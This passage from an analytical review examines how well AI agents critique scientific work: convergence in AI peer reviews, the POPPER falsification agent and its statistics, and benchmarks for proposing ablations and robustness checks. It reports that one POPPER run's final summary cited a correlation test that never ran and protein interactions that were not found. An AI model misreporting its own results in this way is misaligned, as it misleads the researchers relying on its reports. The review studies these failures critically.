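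This sevenfold difference exaggerates the gap, because the share of matching pairs falls as reviews get longer. Two reviews that make the same five points match in 5 of 25 pairs (20%), while two that make the same nine points match in 9 of 81 (11%), although they agree just as completely. Adjusted for average length, an AI criticism had about 0.9 matches in another AI review and a human criticism had about 0.3 in another human review, so AI reviewers agreed with one another roughly three times as much as people did. Asking each AI reviewer for its five most important points probably contributed, since reviewers are more likely to agree on the main problems than on small ones.

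Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, used a measure that is less sensitive to length and applied it to reviews that conferences and journals had actually received. A language model lists the problems in each review and groups those that are the same. The critique overlap of reviews A and B is the number of problems they share divided by the number in the shorter list:

overlap(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / min(|A|, |B|)

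The two studies' percentages are not comparable because they use different denominators. If one review raises eight problems, another raises five, and they have one in common, the overlap is 1/5, or 20%. On Kim and colleagues' measure, the same reviews would match in 1 of 40 pairs of problems, or 2.5%.

Gusev found that the average overlap between reviews of the same paper at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for the 2027 conference. The 2027 reviews became public in November 2026. The overlap had been between 9% and 11% in every year from 2020 to 2025. Gusev also ran MELD, a program that detects machine-written text, on every review. The table groups pairs of ICLR reviews by whether MELD flagged neither, one or both.

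| Flagged reviews in the pair | Share of pairs, 2026 (%) | Share of pairs, 2027 (%) | Overlap, 2026 (%) | Overlap, 2027 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 | 15.1 | 10.8 | 14.5 |
| One | 46.6 | 44.6 | 11.9 | 17.9 |
| Two | 21.3 | 40.4 | 14.1 | 27.5 |
| All pairs | 100 | 100 | 12.0 | 21.3 |

Papers whose reviewers use language models may differ from other papers, so Gusev also compared flagged and unflagged reviews of the same paper. Overlap was higher between two flagged reviews than between two unflagged ones, by 3.0 percentage points in 2024–2025 and 4.5 points in 2026–2027. In five groups of journals, the gap was 5.4 points.

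Similar wording makes points easier to match, but it can explain only a small part of why machine-written reviews overlap more. Gusev had a language model rewrite pairs of human reviews from before 2023 while keeping their content. Polishing the language raised the overlap by 0.5 points, and rewriting each review from an outline raised it by 0.9. Gusev also considered whether the detector simply picks out people who make common criticisms. If so, reviews with high detector scores should have overlapped more even before ChatGPT existed. In 2020 they overlapped 3.3 points less, and by 2023 there was practically no difference.

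These are good tests of specific failure hypotheses, but they do not show how much of the rise language models caused. MELD flags about 40% of human reviews that a model has only polished, so a flag does not mean that a model chose the criticisms. Overlap also rose by 3.7 points between reviews that MELD did not flag. Gusev suggests that some reviewers may take their points from a language model and rewrite them in their own words, which no detector could identify. ICLR also changed its review form for 2027 to ask for "critical weaknesses", which may have directed reviewers towards the same major problems.

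Reviews have lost only a little variety so far. Three reviews of an ICLR paper contained 19.0 different problems in 2027, down from 19.9 in 2026. The third review added 5.5 problems that were not in the other two, down from 6.1.

Gusev, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI reviewers converge?*, also found that reviews generated by language models resemble one another more than human reviews do. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, had AI reviewers assess 60 ICLR papers. AI reviews of the same paper had an average text similarity of 0.88, compared with 0.81 for the conference's own reviews, on a scale where identical reviews score 1.

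Baumann and colleagues' measure compares whole texts, so it reflects both the content of a review and its wording. When Gusev applied a similar measure to ICLR reviews, it barely changed between 2026 and 2027, while the share of common problems almost doubled. Similarity between whole texts is therefore weak evidence about whether reviews share criticisms.

### Are the repeated objections generic?

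A criticism that two reviewers share is not necessarily generic, since both may have noticed the same unusual flaw. Generic objections do not account for the rise in overlap at ICLR. Gusev had the language model mark a criticism as specific if it named a concrete element of the paper, such as an equation, a dataset or a rival method. Among specific criticisms alone, overlap still rose from 11.1% to 20.6%. However, this definition is broad. "There is no comparison with method X" counts as specific because it names X, although a reviewer could write that sentence about almost any paper by changing the name.

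The kinds of criticism at ICLR have changed too. Complaints about clarity fell from 24% of all criticisms in 2020–2022 to 10% in 2027. Requests for broader experiments rose from 13% to 18%, and criticisms of the statistics rose from 2% to 7%. A criticism of the statistics is more likely than a complaint about clarity to lead to a test, so part of this change may be an improvement.

AI reviewers often repeat the same phrases in their questions. Baumann and colleagues found "how does the method handle" in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, and "if not, can you comment on" in GPT-5.1's reviews of 13.3%. No phrase in the conference's own reviews reached 1%. But thousands of people wrote the conference's reviews, while each model reviewed every paper. A fairer baseline would be many reviews by one person, who probably repeats phrases too. A stock phrase can also begin a good question, depending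 on what the method is supposed to handle.

In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) collected the weaknesses that people and three language models had identified in 300 ICLR papers, and used a computer to sort them into 14 themes. The themes included weak comparisons with baselines, small-scale experiments, missing ablations (experiments that remove one part of a method to see whether it matters) and limited novelty. The sorting method places every statement in some theme, so having only 14 themes does not show that reviewers repeat themselves. The models complained more often than people about missing baselines and less often about how much computing a method needed.

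Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, compared 12 models with human reviewers on 898 papers. Nearly all the models devoted a smaller share of their criticisms to clarity than the humans did, and many devoted a larger share to reproducibility, by as much as 13 percentage points. The researchers had told the models to assess reproducibility as one of six headings, which may have led them to criticize it more.

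Requests for more detail often sound rigorous without challenging the paper's claim. In Kim and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle-physics paper because its authors had not published everything needed to repeat the analysis. A specialist replied that laboratories at CERN, the European centre for particle physics, keep such material internally, and called the comment irrelevant. The material would have let others check the result, but GPT-5.2 gave no reason to think the result was wrong.

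The most common complaint about the AI reviewers in that study was that they did not know a field's customs, which accounted for 54 of the 260 comments on their weaknesses. Excessive demands came next (46), followed by claims that something was missing when the paper contained it (37). For example, Claude Opus 4.5 objected that a paper on air pollution ignored a known bias in climate models. The objection would have been a good one if the paper had not already described a correction for that bias. Li and colleagues also cite a finding that language models are 4.5 times as likely as people to repeat limitations that the authors have already admitted.

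### Why reviewers converge, and what might help

One possible cause of this convergence is instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant by showing it example requests with good answers. Baumann and colleagues connect their results to earlier research showing that tuned models give similar answers to open-ended requests. That similarity would explain why models from different companies make the same criticisms. Researchers could test this explanation by having a raw model and its tuned version review the same papers, but these studies compared tuned models only with people or with one another.

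The instructions given to the reviewers are another likely cause. Kim and colleagues gave all three models the same prompt, which ranked the criteria by priority. They later tested a newer model, GPT-5.4, and raised its limit from five criticisms to fifteen. With the higher limit, GPT-5.4 wrote an average of 7.4 criticisms per paper, up from 3.6, and matched 42% of the best human criticisms, up from 27%. An automated judge gave about 95% of its criticisms the top rating. The model had apparently been leaving out good points because of the lower limit, which can easily be fixed by asking for more.

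The scientific literature may also be part of the cause. Journals publish far more successes than failures, so a model trained on papers is exposed to many controls that came out as hoped and few promising results that later proved wrong. Working scientists see such failures in their own laboratories. This could explain why, with the wireless patch, the agent found the contradiction and the scientist thought of an explanation. This is a conjecture, but researchers could test it by training a model on detailed accounts of failed experiments and checking whether its failure hypotheses improve.

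Training models on reviews does not obviously help. In *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, on official ICLR reviews. In their example, the trained model criticised a paper on video generation for lacking detailed discussions of its limitations and potential applications. Both objections are generic. Official reviews contain many like them, and rarely record what happened when someone followed one up.

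Ho and colleagues then used this model to write new reviews and trained successors on different mixtures of official and machine-written ones. When the last round of training used only machine-written reviews, the successor's reviews of the same paper were about 11% less varied than when it used only official reviews. If companies train future models on published reviews, and language models write more of those reviews, reviews could keep becoming more alike. But large companies may filter their training data, and the size of the effect in one small model is a poor guide to its size in theirs.

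Some agreement is desirable, because competent reviewers should notice the same serious flaws. All three AI reviewers objected that the paper on extreme temperatures added deaths from heat and cold to deaths from COVID-19 as if the two were independent. The pandemic had strained hospitals and weakened many people, which could have made heat more deadly. The paper's main totals depended on the assumption of independence, so a review without this objection would have been worse. In Kim and colleagues' data as a whole, scientists more often considered AI criticisms highly significant when human reviewers had also made them.

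Researchers have tried several ways to get more varied or more specific criticism. Using models from different companies is not enough, since the three AI reviewers in Kim and colleagues' study already came from three companies. Dividing the work among several agents seems more promising. In MARG, a 2024 system described by Li and colleagues, a leader, workers and experts discuss a paper. Li and colleagues report that it cut the share of generic comments from 60% to 29%. The AAAI reviewer checked aspects such as experiments, correctness and significance in separate stages, and found more seeded errors than a single prompt did. Neither result shows that the system proposed more tests, since a comment can be specific without suggesting a test.

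Ho and colleagues tried to restore variety to machine-written reviews by changing the model's internal activations while it wrote, guided by the difference between official and machine-written reviews. Reviews of different papers became slightly more varied, but repeated reviews of the same paper became more alike. This makes the method a poor choice for anyone who runs a reviewer several times on one paper to find new ideas.

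A mix of human and AI reviewers raises more varied objections than AI reviewers alone. In Kim and colleagues' data, an AI reviewer repeated 27% of a person's criticisms, and a second person repeated 26%. Replacing one of three human reviewers with an AI would therefore leave the range of objections about as wide.

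## What tests do agents design when they are told to falsify a hypothesis?

When told to falsify a hypothesis, agents design and run tests, but nearly all the published examples are standard analyses of existing data. The best-documented system, POPPER, tests the opposite of the claim, so a significant result supports the claim. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, built POPPER on 2024 language models and tried it on hypotheses from six fields, including biology, sociology and economics.

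### How POPPER works

One of the hypotheses was that the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2 (IL-2), a protein that immune cells use to signal to one another. The null hypothesis is that ZAP70 has no such effect. POPPER tests the null hypothesis in rounds:

1. A design agent proposes a pattern that should appear in the data if ZAP70 regulates IL-2 and should be absent if it does not. The agent knows which tables and columns exist but has not analysed them.
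2. The agent criticises and revises its own proposal. It considers whether the test fits the null hypothesis, repeats an earlier test or needs data that POPPER lacks.
3. A second model, the relevance checker, scores the proposal from 0.1 to 1, and POPPER discards proposals with low scores.
4. An execution agent writes and runs the code. It reports a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the test's null hypothesis is true.
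5. POPPER converts the p-value into an e-value (explained below) and multiplies it by the e-values from earlier rounds.
6. If the product reaches 1/α, POPPER rejects the null hypothesis and counts the claim as validated. Otherwise it starts another round, up to a limit of three or five tests.

Here α is the highest acceptable rate of Type-I errors, which are rejections of a true null hypothesis. In this case, a Type-I error means validating a false claim. Huang and colleagues set α to 0.1, so the product had to reach 10.

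An e-value is a number, never negative, that averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. One can think of it as the payout on a one-pound bet against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, such bets make no profit on average, so a large payout is evidence against it. POPPER uses this formula, where κ lies between 0 and 1:

e = κ p^(κ−1)

The published runs are consistent with κ = 0.5, which gives e = 0.5/√p. A p-value of 0.25 gives an e-value of 1, which leaves the product unchanged. Smaller p-values raise the product, and larger ones lower it by at most half. A p-value of 0.0025 gives an e-value of 10, which is enough to validate a claim in a single round.

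Multiplying e-values is like staking all the winnings on the next bet. If each bet is fair given everything that came before, the product also averages at most 1, so it reaches 10 at most 10% of the time, even though POPPER checks it after every round and stops as soon as it succeeds. Stopping this way with ordinary p-values would raise the error rate.

The guarantee rests on three assumptions:

- If the main null hypothesis is true, the null hypothesis of every individual test is true as well.
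- Each e-value averages at most 1 under the null hypothesis, given the data POPPER has already used, and the models' training did not depend on the data.
- The decision to stop depends only on data that POPPER has already used.

The program enforces the stopping rule. Whether a test really follows from the hypothesis depends on the agents' judgement.

The table shows the ZAP70 run. I​t includes the e-value for each round, calculated from the published p-values.

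| Round | Pattern tested | p-value | e-value | Reported product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ZAP70's protein binds to proteins in the IL-2 pathway | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | ZAP70 is more active in tissues where IL-2 pathway genes are more active | 0.0088 | 5.33 | 2.67 |
| 3 | Genetic variants that alter ZAP70's activity also alter the IL-2 pathway | none | none | none |
| 4 | Rare variants of ZAP70 go with immune traits related to IL-2 | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.78 |

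The final product should be about 61.5 if the failed third round did not count. The reported value is 30.78, which fits only if that round multiplied the product by 0.5. Huang and colleagues write that POPPER records a failed test and moves on, and their pseudocode leaves the test out of the product. But in another published run, the execution agent reported a p-value of 1 for a test it could not perform, and POPPER halved the product. The same thing probably happened here. Halving does not weaken the guarantee, because it only makes a claim harder to validate, and both figures are well above 10.

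### Which hypothesis the tests can refute

POPPER's agents try to refute the null hypothesis, as most statistical tests do, whereas Popper wanted scientists to try to refute the theory itself. Huang and colleagues tell the design agent that a good falsification test should provide strong evidence for the main hypothesis. If all the agent's tests come out significant, the claim gains support, and if none do, POPPER reports insufficient evidence.

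This can still be a severe test in Mayo's sense, because a false claim has at most a 10% chance of passing if the assumptions hold. A failure is weaker evidence than a pass, because POPPER also misses many true claims. Suppose it validates 60% of true claims and 10% of false ones, which is close to the measured rates. A pass then multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by 6, while a failure divides them by only 2.25. In a summary for lay readers, Huang and colleagues write that a hypothesis becomes more trustworthy if it survives the tests. That is a fair description of POPPER's strength, but a system that mainly produces support is a poor model for an agent that finds out what is wrong with a claim.

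Support is also less convincing when POPPER screens many hypotheses. If 50 of 1,000 are true, the same rates give 30 correct validations and 95 false ones. Huang and colleagues point out this problem and suggest controlling the false discovery rate, the average share of false claims among those validated. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) uses e-values to control this rate when studying AI models' behaviour. The usual method accepts the top k of m hypotheses only if each has an e-value of at least m/(αk). Accepting 30 of 1,000 at α = 0.1 would require each to have an e-value of at least 333, so ZAP70's 30.78 would no longer be enough.

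### Error rates on shuffled data

Huang and colleagues measured how often POPPER validates true and false claims. Some of the true claims came from DiscoveryBench, a collection drawn from published research in the six fields. The others were about genes that regulate IL-2 or interferon-gamma, another immune protein. These claims came from an experiment in which biologists switched genes on and off in human T cells, a type of immune cell. The researchers created false claims by shuffling the columns of the data, which breaks the links between variables.

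| Percentage of claims validated | DiscoveryBench | IL-2 | Interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims, POPPER | 10.3 | 8.2 | 8.5 |
| False claims, POPPER without relevance checker | 13.4 | 34.0 | 30.0 |
| True claims, POPPER | 63.8 | 58.0 | 59.1 |
| True claims, one coding agent without POPPER | 38.3 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

POPPER kept false validations close to the 10% limit and found far more true claims than a single coding agent. The relevance checker was essential for the two immune proteins. A capable model was also essential. When Huang and colleagues ran POPPER on Claude Haiku 3.5, a smaller model, it validated 78% of the false IL-2 claims. The formula was the same, so the agent must have broken the assumptions behind it.

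Shuffled data are an easy test of whether an agent can avoid false claims. In real data, two variables are often linked because a third affects both, but shuffling removes these links too. The published run on the gene LCP2 shows why this matters.

In the first round, the execution agent printed a shortened list of genes, did not see LCP2 or IL-2 among the six names displayed, and concluded that the data were missing. In the second round it found no relevant protein interactions, and in the third it found only a weak link between variants of LCP2 and immune traits. The product was then 0.41. Next, the agent compared LCP2's activity in blood, spleen and an immune cell line with its activity in 51 other tissues, using the same table in which it had failed to find the gene. LCP2 was much more active in the immune tissues (p = 0.00008), and the product rose to 22.7.

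The claim about LCP2 was true, but this test gave it little support, because any gene with some other role in immune cells would pass. The relevance checker wrote that LCP2 could be active in these cells without regulating IL-2, yet it gave the test a score of 0.8 and accepted it. In a run on another gene, RAB39A, the design agent rejected the same kind of test for this reason.

The agents had therefore stated a good failure hypothesis but had not built a test for it. Such a test could compare LCP2 with other genes that are about equally active in immune tissues. If LCP2's link to IL-2 were no stronger than theirs, the result would count against the idea that this evidence points to LCP2 in particular.

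The immune-tissue test would rarely validate a false claim on shuffled data, because shuffling also breaks the link between genes and tissues. A harder evaluation would leave the data intact and use genes that are active in T cells but had no effect on IL-2 in the switching experiment. POPPER's false validation rate on those genes could be much higher than 10%.

### A control that counted the wrong way

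The agents came closest to a real challenge in a run on the gene GRAP2, which does regulate IL-2 according to the answer key. All four tests used the same table of gene activity in different tissues:

| Test | p-value | e-value | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between GRAP2 and IL-2 | 0.031 | 2.84 | 2.84 |
| Tissues without active GRAP2 also lack active IL-2 | 0.183 | 1.17 | 3.32 |
| Correlation after allowing for general gene activity | 0.028 | 2.99 | 9.91 |
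| Correlation compared with those of 500 random genes | 0.056 | 2.11 | 20.94 |

The design agent's third test addressed the possibility that GRAP2 and IL-2 rise and fall together only because some tissues are more active overall. It corrected for this with GAPDH, a gene that nearly all cells use. The last test checked whether GRAP2 was more closely linked to IL-2 than a randomly chosen gene was.

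GRAP2 barely stood out from the random genes, about 5.6% of which had a correlation with IL-2 at least as strong. A table in another run on the same collection lists 18,639 genes, so roughly a thousand of them would probably do as well as GRAP2. A sceptical biologist would take this as a reason to doubt the claim, but POPPER raises its product whenever a p-value is below 0.25. The random-gene control therefore doubled the product, and the claim passed the threshold.

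Three of the tests also measured nearly the same correlation, which breaks the assumption that each e-value is fair given the data already used. The effect on the error rate may be small, because the conversion from p-values is conservative. Even if POPPER ran exactly the same test up to five times, it would validate a false claim just under 10% of the time. But a reader who sees four tests may think the claim has passed four independent tests.

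### What goes wrong, and how new the tests are

Huang and colleagues analysed 128 runs in which POPPER reached the wrong conclusion. A language model labelled the causes, and people checked 30 of the runs and agreed with 93% of the labels. The most common problem was misinterpreted p-values (35.9%), followed by tests too weak to settle the question (28.1%), tests that did not follow from the hypothesis (17.2%) and faulty code or methods (8.6%).

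In the RAB39A run, one such error raised the product of the e-values to about one million. The design agent proposed to test whether genetic variants near RAB39A affect immune traits related to IL-2. The execution agent instead looked up whether they affect the activity of RAB39A itself in a type of white blood cell. They do, with a p-value of 2.81 × 10⁻¹³. The stricter method for screening many hypotheses would not have caught this error, because it assumes that the e-values are valid.

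Huang and colleagues found only one hallucination in the 128 failed runs, but their error analysis leaves out mistakes in runs that reached the right answer. For LCP2, the final summary cited a strong correlation with IL-2 and significant protein interactions, although the correlation test had never run and the interaction test had found no interactions with the IL-2 pathway.

Newer models still make errors of interpretation. *Fisher-R1* (2026) introduces 425 hypothesis-testing tasks based on real scientific data. In one example, GPT-5.4 noticed outliers that made linear regression unsuitable but, as with LCP2, did not change the test, and it reported a false discovery.

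Three of the paper's authors rated 90 of POPPER's proposed tests and considered 77% strongly relevant, compared with 84% for the relevance checker. The rating scale measured how much a result would support or refute the hypothesis and how closely the test was tied to the hypothesis's mechanism, but it did not directly measure whether a false claim would fail the test.

Huang and colleagues also asked nine biologists and bioinformaticians to test 18 hypotheses about IL-2, half of them true. The participants did about as well as POPPER, although such a small study could have detected only a large difference. POPPER was 9.7 times faster and ran 2.5 times as many statistical tests. It mostly chose the same kinds of test as the participants, such as correlations in gene activity, protein interactions and the effects of genetic variants.

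Nearly all of these tests are established checks under the four grades of criticism. None of the published tests is a new kind of test, and none is a generic objection, since every test has to produce a p-value. The tests for ZAP70, LCP2 and RAB39A are so similar that one could reuse most of them by changing the gene name. The correction for general gene activity in the GRAP2 run begins with a failure hypothesis, but that hypothesis applies to any correlation between two genes. A claim-specific test might control for the number of T cells in each tissue, since both GRAP2 and IL-2 are active in those cells.

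The agents had little opportunity to invent a new test. The IL-2 and interferon-gamma hypotheses all had the same form, the data came from a fixed set of tables, and the participants in the human study also used standard methods. POPPER therefore shows that agents can choose and run suitable established tests without a person naming them, but it provides little evidence about whether they could invent a test for an unusual claim.

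### Testing a statistical model instead of a sentence

An earlier system comes closer to testing the claim itself. *CriticAL* (Li, Vajipey and colleagues, 2024) gave a language model a description of a dataset and the code of a statistical model fitted to it. The language model proposed test statistics, which are numbers computed from the data, such as the average or the spread. CriticAL then simulated many datasets from the fitted model and calculated the share in which the statistic was at least as large as in the real data. A very small share is a significant result, which here is evidence against the fitted model and so against the claim.

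One experiment tested CriticAL on synthetic data about radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses. The radon level depended on uranium in the ground and on whether the measurement came from the basement or the first floor. The model under test left out the floor. CriticAL made 20 criticisms, five of which were significant after a correction for the number of tests. Four of the five correctly identified the floor as the problem. The fifth correctly noted that the model did not reproduce the range of radon levels, but did not explain why. When a language model criticised the same model without running tests, it often recommended adding irrelevant variables, such as the county.

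Some of the statistics CriticAL proposed are established checks. It proposed kurtosis, a standard measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are, for data with more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce. Other statistics were more specific, such as a comparison of the spread in basements with the spread on first floors, proposed for a model of radon levels that assumed the same spread everywhere. This test uses ordinary standard deviations, but it is claim-specific because it checks one doubtful assumption of that model.

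In simulations where the model being tested was correct, CriticAL also raised false alarms only about as often as the chosen significance threshold allowed. When another language model used the criticisms to revise models of real data, the revised models predicted clearly better on 82% of the datasets. But CriticAL saw only a description of the data, not the values. It missed, for example, that a model of mesquite trees could predict negative values for a quantity that is never negative.

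A fitted model is easier to test than a sentence such as "GRAP2 regulates IL-2". The model implies a distribution for the whole dataset, so any statistic computed from the data is a possible test. With a sentence, the agent first has to work out what one would observe if it were false. Rejecting a fitted model also proves less, because practically all such models simplify, and with enough data some statistic will show a mismatch between the model and the data. The comparison of basements and first floors is useful because it shows what to change in the model.

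### Does asking for falsification lead to better explanations?

More recently, *ULTRADISCOVERY* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a simulated world in which they could intervene. It taught them a simple theory of that world and then let them discover that the theory failed. Several objects that looked separate were really one hidden individual appearing as each in turn, and the agents had to work this out from instrument readings. One scaffold was modelled on POPPER but was closer to Popper's idea, because it made agents keep several rival explanations and choose tests that could refute at least one of them.

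The scaffold made agents experiment more, and runs without any intervention fell from 18 of 39 to 5 of 39. But agents made an average of only 0.26 more discoveries per run, out of a possible 18, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.56, so the true gain may be zero.

One possible reason is that an agent can test only the explanations it has thought of, and refuting one bad explanation after another may never lead to the right one. In the rest of the experiment, agents without help rejected the central assumption of the theory they had been taught in 46% of runs on average, but none proposed the hidden individual. Newer agents got somewhat further. Claude Fable 5.1, running in Claude Code, redefined the variables as the hidden law required in five of eight runs, but it did not state the hidden identity either.

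### Testing drug targets

*TRIAGE* (Xing, 2026) presents a system in which one agent nominates drug targets, the molecules a drug is meant to act on, and two others try to show that those targets are bad choices. One of the two searches for evidence, and the other simulates what happens when a drug disturbs the target. Unlike POPPER, TRIAGE is meant to eliminate hypotheses. A bad target can waste years of work, and more than 90% of drug candidates fail in clinical trials, often because the target was wrong, so even a moderately accurate filter could be valuable.

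Xing evaluates TRIAGE partly on the outcomes of past trials. This is a realistic standard, but the language model's training data may have included reports of those trials. The model could then reject a target because those reports said the drug failed, without having found a test that would have predicted the failure.

Simulated patients avoid this problem. *DrugTargetWorld* (2026) generates artificial medical databases, each with 54,000 participants, in which the researchers know the true causes of disease but the agents do not. The agents have to identify good targets, judge whether the evidence is causal, and detect biases, among other tasks. The best of nine agents, Opus 5, scored 39.98 out of 100. The score combines several skills, so it is not the percentage of targets the agent got right. A falsifying agent could be tested the same way, by counting how many false targets and how many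 true ones it rejects.

### The case for putting falsification first

Fa and Culjak argue that researchers who use agents to analyse existing data should have to show how they tried to refute the result. They say the agent that produces an analysis should also propose other explanations and run checks that would overturn the conclusion if it came from bias, measurement error or arbitrary choices. Journals could require the data and code, and reviewers could have their own agents try to refute the main claim.

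Part of their argument is that agents save researchers time. Scientists have always known that they should try to refute their own results, but each extra check took time they could have spent on another paper. If an agent can produce an analysis with almost no work from the researcher, it can also try to refute that analysis just as easily, so researchers have less of an excuse for skipping these checks.

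The vitamin D experiment described earlier was meant to show the danger of using agents to support a hypothesis instead of trying to falsify it. It is weaker evidence of agents' own inventiveness than it may seem, because the instructions specified much of each analysis. The first agent was told to apply the survey's weights and adjust for income, education, weight and smoking, among other things. The second was told to ignore the weights, adjust for little more than age and sex, and consider studying only a subgroup.

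The second agent was told to make an association disappear, which is what a reviewer's agent would try to do. This is a problem for the proposal because an agent can search for an analysis that breaks a true claim as easily as for one that supports a false claim. A failed check should therefore count against a claim only if the check had a good chance of finding a real effect, and the agent should have to say in advance which checks it will run.

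Fa and Culjak also argue that no amount of reanalysis can replace new measurements. When a coding agent writes a faulty program, running it exposes the fault, so each attempt narrows the possibilities. An agent that tries different statistical models on the same data often adds plausible explanations instead of eliminating them. For example, low vitamin D might contribute to depression, or depressed people might get less of the sunlight the body needs to make vitamin D. Both explanations predict the same association in a survey, but a trial that gave vitamin D to a random half of the participants could tell them apart. Fa and Culjak therefore object that POPPER's "experiments" only analyse stored data, and cite the RAB39A error as an example of the risk.

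This argument is right about claims of cause and effect, but it goes too far if it means that existing data cannot refute anything. Comparing LCP2 with similar genes, for example, would need no new measurements. Some existing data also come close to an experiment. People inherit their genetic variants before they develop depression, so depression cannot have caused them. If variants that lower vitamin D had no link to depression in a large enough sample, that would count against the claim that low vitamin D causes depression.

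The two arguments are also in tension. Refutation is nearly free when it consists of reanalysis, but Fa and Culjak consider reanalysis insufficient. The trials and laboratory experiments they consider necessary still require money and time, even if an agent designs them for free. They expect automated laboratories to remove this difference, and cite one in which GPT-5 helped improve a method for making proteins. Until such laboratories are common, someone will usually need to decide which of an agent's proposed experiments is worth running.

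## Can agents propose and choose the experiments that would expose a flaw?

Agents can propose sensible experiments, but most evidence suggests that they are poor at choosing the most informative one. Someone has to turn an objection into an experiment to find out whether it is right, and few laboratories can afford to run every experiment an agent suggests. POPPER's design agent largely avoided this problem because its tests required only computing time.

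Suppose researchers add a memory module to a language model, and its score on a reasoning test rises from 70% to 75%. A reviewer's objection that the gain may come from elsewhere is too vague to test. It becomes a failure hypothesis if the reviewer adds that the module made the model larger and any model of that size would have gained as much. To test this, the researchers could replace the module with an ordinary layer of the same size. If the score stays near 75%, the memory did not cause the gain, but if it drops to about 70%, size does not explain it.

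Replacing the memory module and removing it are both ablations, since an ablation can change part of a method or remove it. But removing the module would not answer the reviewer, because the score would fall back to 70% whether the gain came from the memory or from the extra size.

### How well models plan ablations

*AblationBench* (Abramovich and Chechik, 2025) measured how often models propose ablations that authors had reported or reviewers had requested. In one task, a model read each of 83 machine-learning papers up to the end of the method section and proposed five ablations. Three language models then voted on whether each proposal matched an ablation reported in the paper, meaning that it changed the same part of the method in a similar way. In the other task, a model read each of 350 complete ICLR submissions and proposed two missing ablations. It got credit if a reviewer had asked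 for the same thing.

The best model, GPT-5.4, found an average of 45% of the ablations on the two kinds of list, and about a third of its proposals matched a listed ablation. Ten PhD students also tried the first task, each with one paper. They scored 0.66 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.43 on a measure that combines the share of the list found with the share of proposals that match (1 is perfect). The students did better largely because they made fewer proposals that didn't match. Ten papers are too few to measure the gap precisely.

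Models were much better at finding ablations that remove a part than ones that change it, although changes made up 59% of the authors' ablations. Changing a part usefully requires a good substitute, but the models often just varied a numerical setting. In the memory example, that might mean trying the module in three sizes, which would not separate the effect of memory from the effect of size either.

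Letting the models work as agents, with access to files and several steps to revise their plans, did not help. GPT-5.4 got the same overall score either way, and agents that took more steps did no better.

In *ABGEN*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the task easier by telling the model which part of the method to ablate. They took 1,500 examples from 807 papers on language processing and had experts rate a sample of the models' designs from 1 to 5. The best model, DeepSeek-R1-0528, averaged 4.11, while designs by human experts averaged 4.80. The gap was widest for fit with the paper's own set-up (4.00 against 4.93) and narrower for the importance of the experiment (4.23 against 4.65).

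These 2025 models often proposed worthwhile experiments but got the details wrong. Brief expert feedback can fix such mistakes. When experts commented on some of GPT-4o's failed designs in at most 50 words, the designs' average soundness rating rose from 2.0 to 4.6 after revision.

### Scoring against the authors' own list

AblationBench uses the ablations from the original authors as its answer key, so it counts a valuable test they did not think of as a miss, just like a bad suggestion. Abramovich and Chechik acknowledge this and checked how often it happens. Of 105 proposals by GPT-5.4, 58 matched the authors' list, 7 were valuable but not on it, and 40 were neither. Counting the seven as correct would raise the share of good proposals from 55% to 62%, so the rule lowers the average score only slightly. But any valuable new kind of test would be among those seven, which the benchmark counts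 as misses.

The authors' list probably also leans towards tests that the method passes, because researchers tend to publish methods that passed their ablations. A model trained to match such lists could learn to propose tests that are unlikely to expose a flaw.

Reviewers' requests make a better answer key in this respect, since they concern experiments missing from the paper. In a sample of 50 papers, the authors accepted the requested ablations as valid in 41 cases. But a model still gets credit only for proposing experiments that a reviewer also requested. Zhao and colleagues' raters could reward an unexpected design because they scored it before seeing the authors' version, although they could revise the score afterwards. Another option is to compare proposals with tests that other researchers published later.

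### Robustness checks in the social sciences

Economists and political scientists often test a result with a robustness check, which repeats the analysis with a different but defensible choice, such as another sample or another set of control variables. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) studied 103 teams of researchers at events held during 2024. Each team had seven hours to reproduce a published result, look for errors in the code, and propose two robustness checks.

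The organisers randomly assigned the teams to work without AI, with help from ChatGPT, or under its lead. Members of AI-led teams were not allowed to read the article, code or data themselves and had to pass everything through ChatGPT.

| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Proposed at least one good check | 100% | 100% | 83% |
| Proposed two good checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |
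| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |

A check counted as good if it was clear, feasible, relevant to the validity of the study's method, and absent from the original study. The last condition is a weak form of novelty, since a textbook check would meet it if the authors had not run it. The AI-led teams were much better at proposing good checks than at finding errors, even with ChatGPT models from 2024. Six of these teams proposed no good check, mostly because their proposals were unclear or repeated the authors' own analyses.

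Agents have since done similar work on a much larger scale. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, gave 324 finance papers to agents built on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5. The agents listed the choices behind each paper's main result and the defensible options for each choice. The median paper had 26 choices and 215 options. One agent then rated the options, discarded the invalid ones, and combined the remaining options for the four to eight most consequential choices. The agents ran every resulting version of the analysis, a median of 192 per paper.

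For claims that something had a positive or negative effect, an average of 25% of the versions kept the published direction with a p-value below 0.10. This does not mean that most of the claims are false, because the agents often had to work with newer or different data and reproduced only 42% of the main estimates when they used the paper's own analysis. Among the claims they could reproduce, an average of 41% of the versions kept the published direction with a p-value below 0.10. A real effect can also lose significance if one of the options adds noise.

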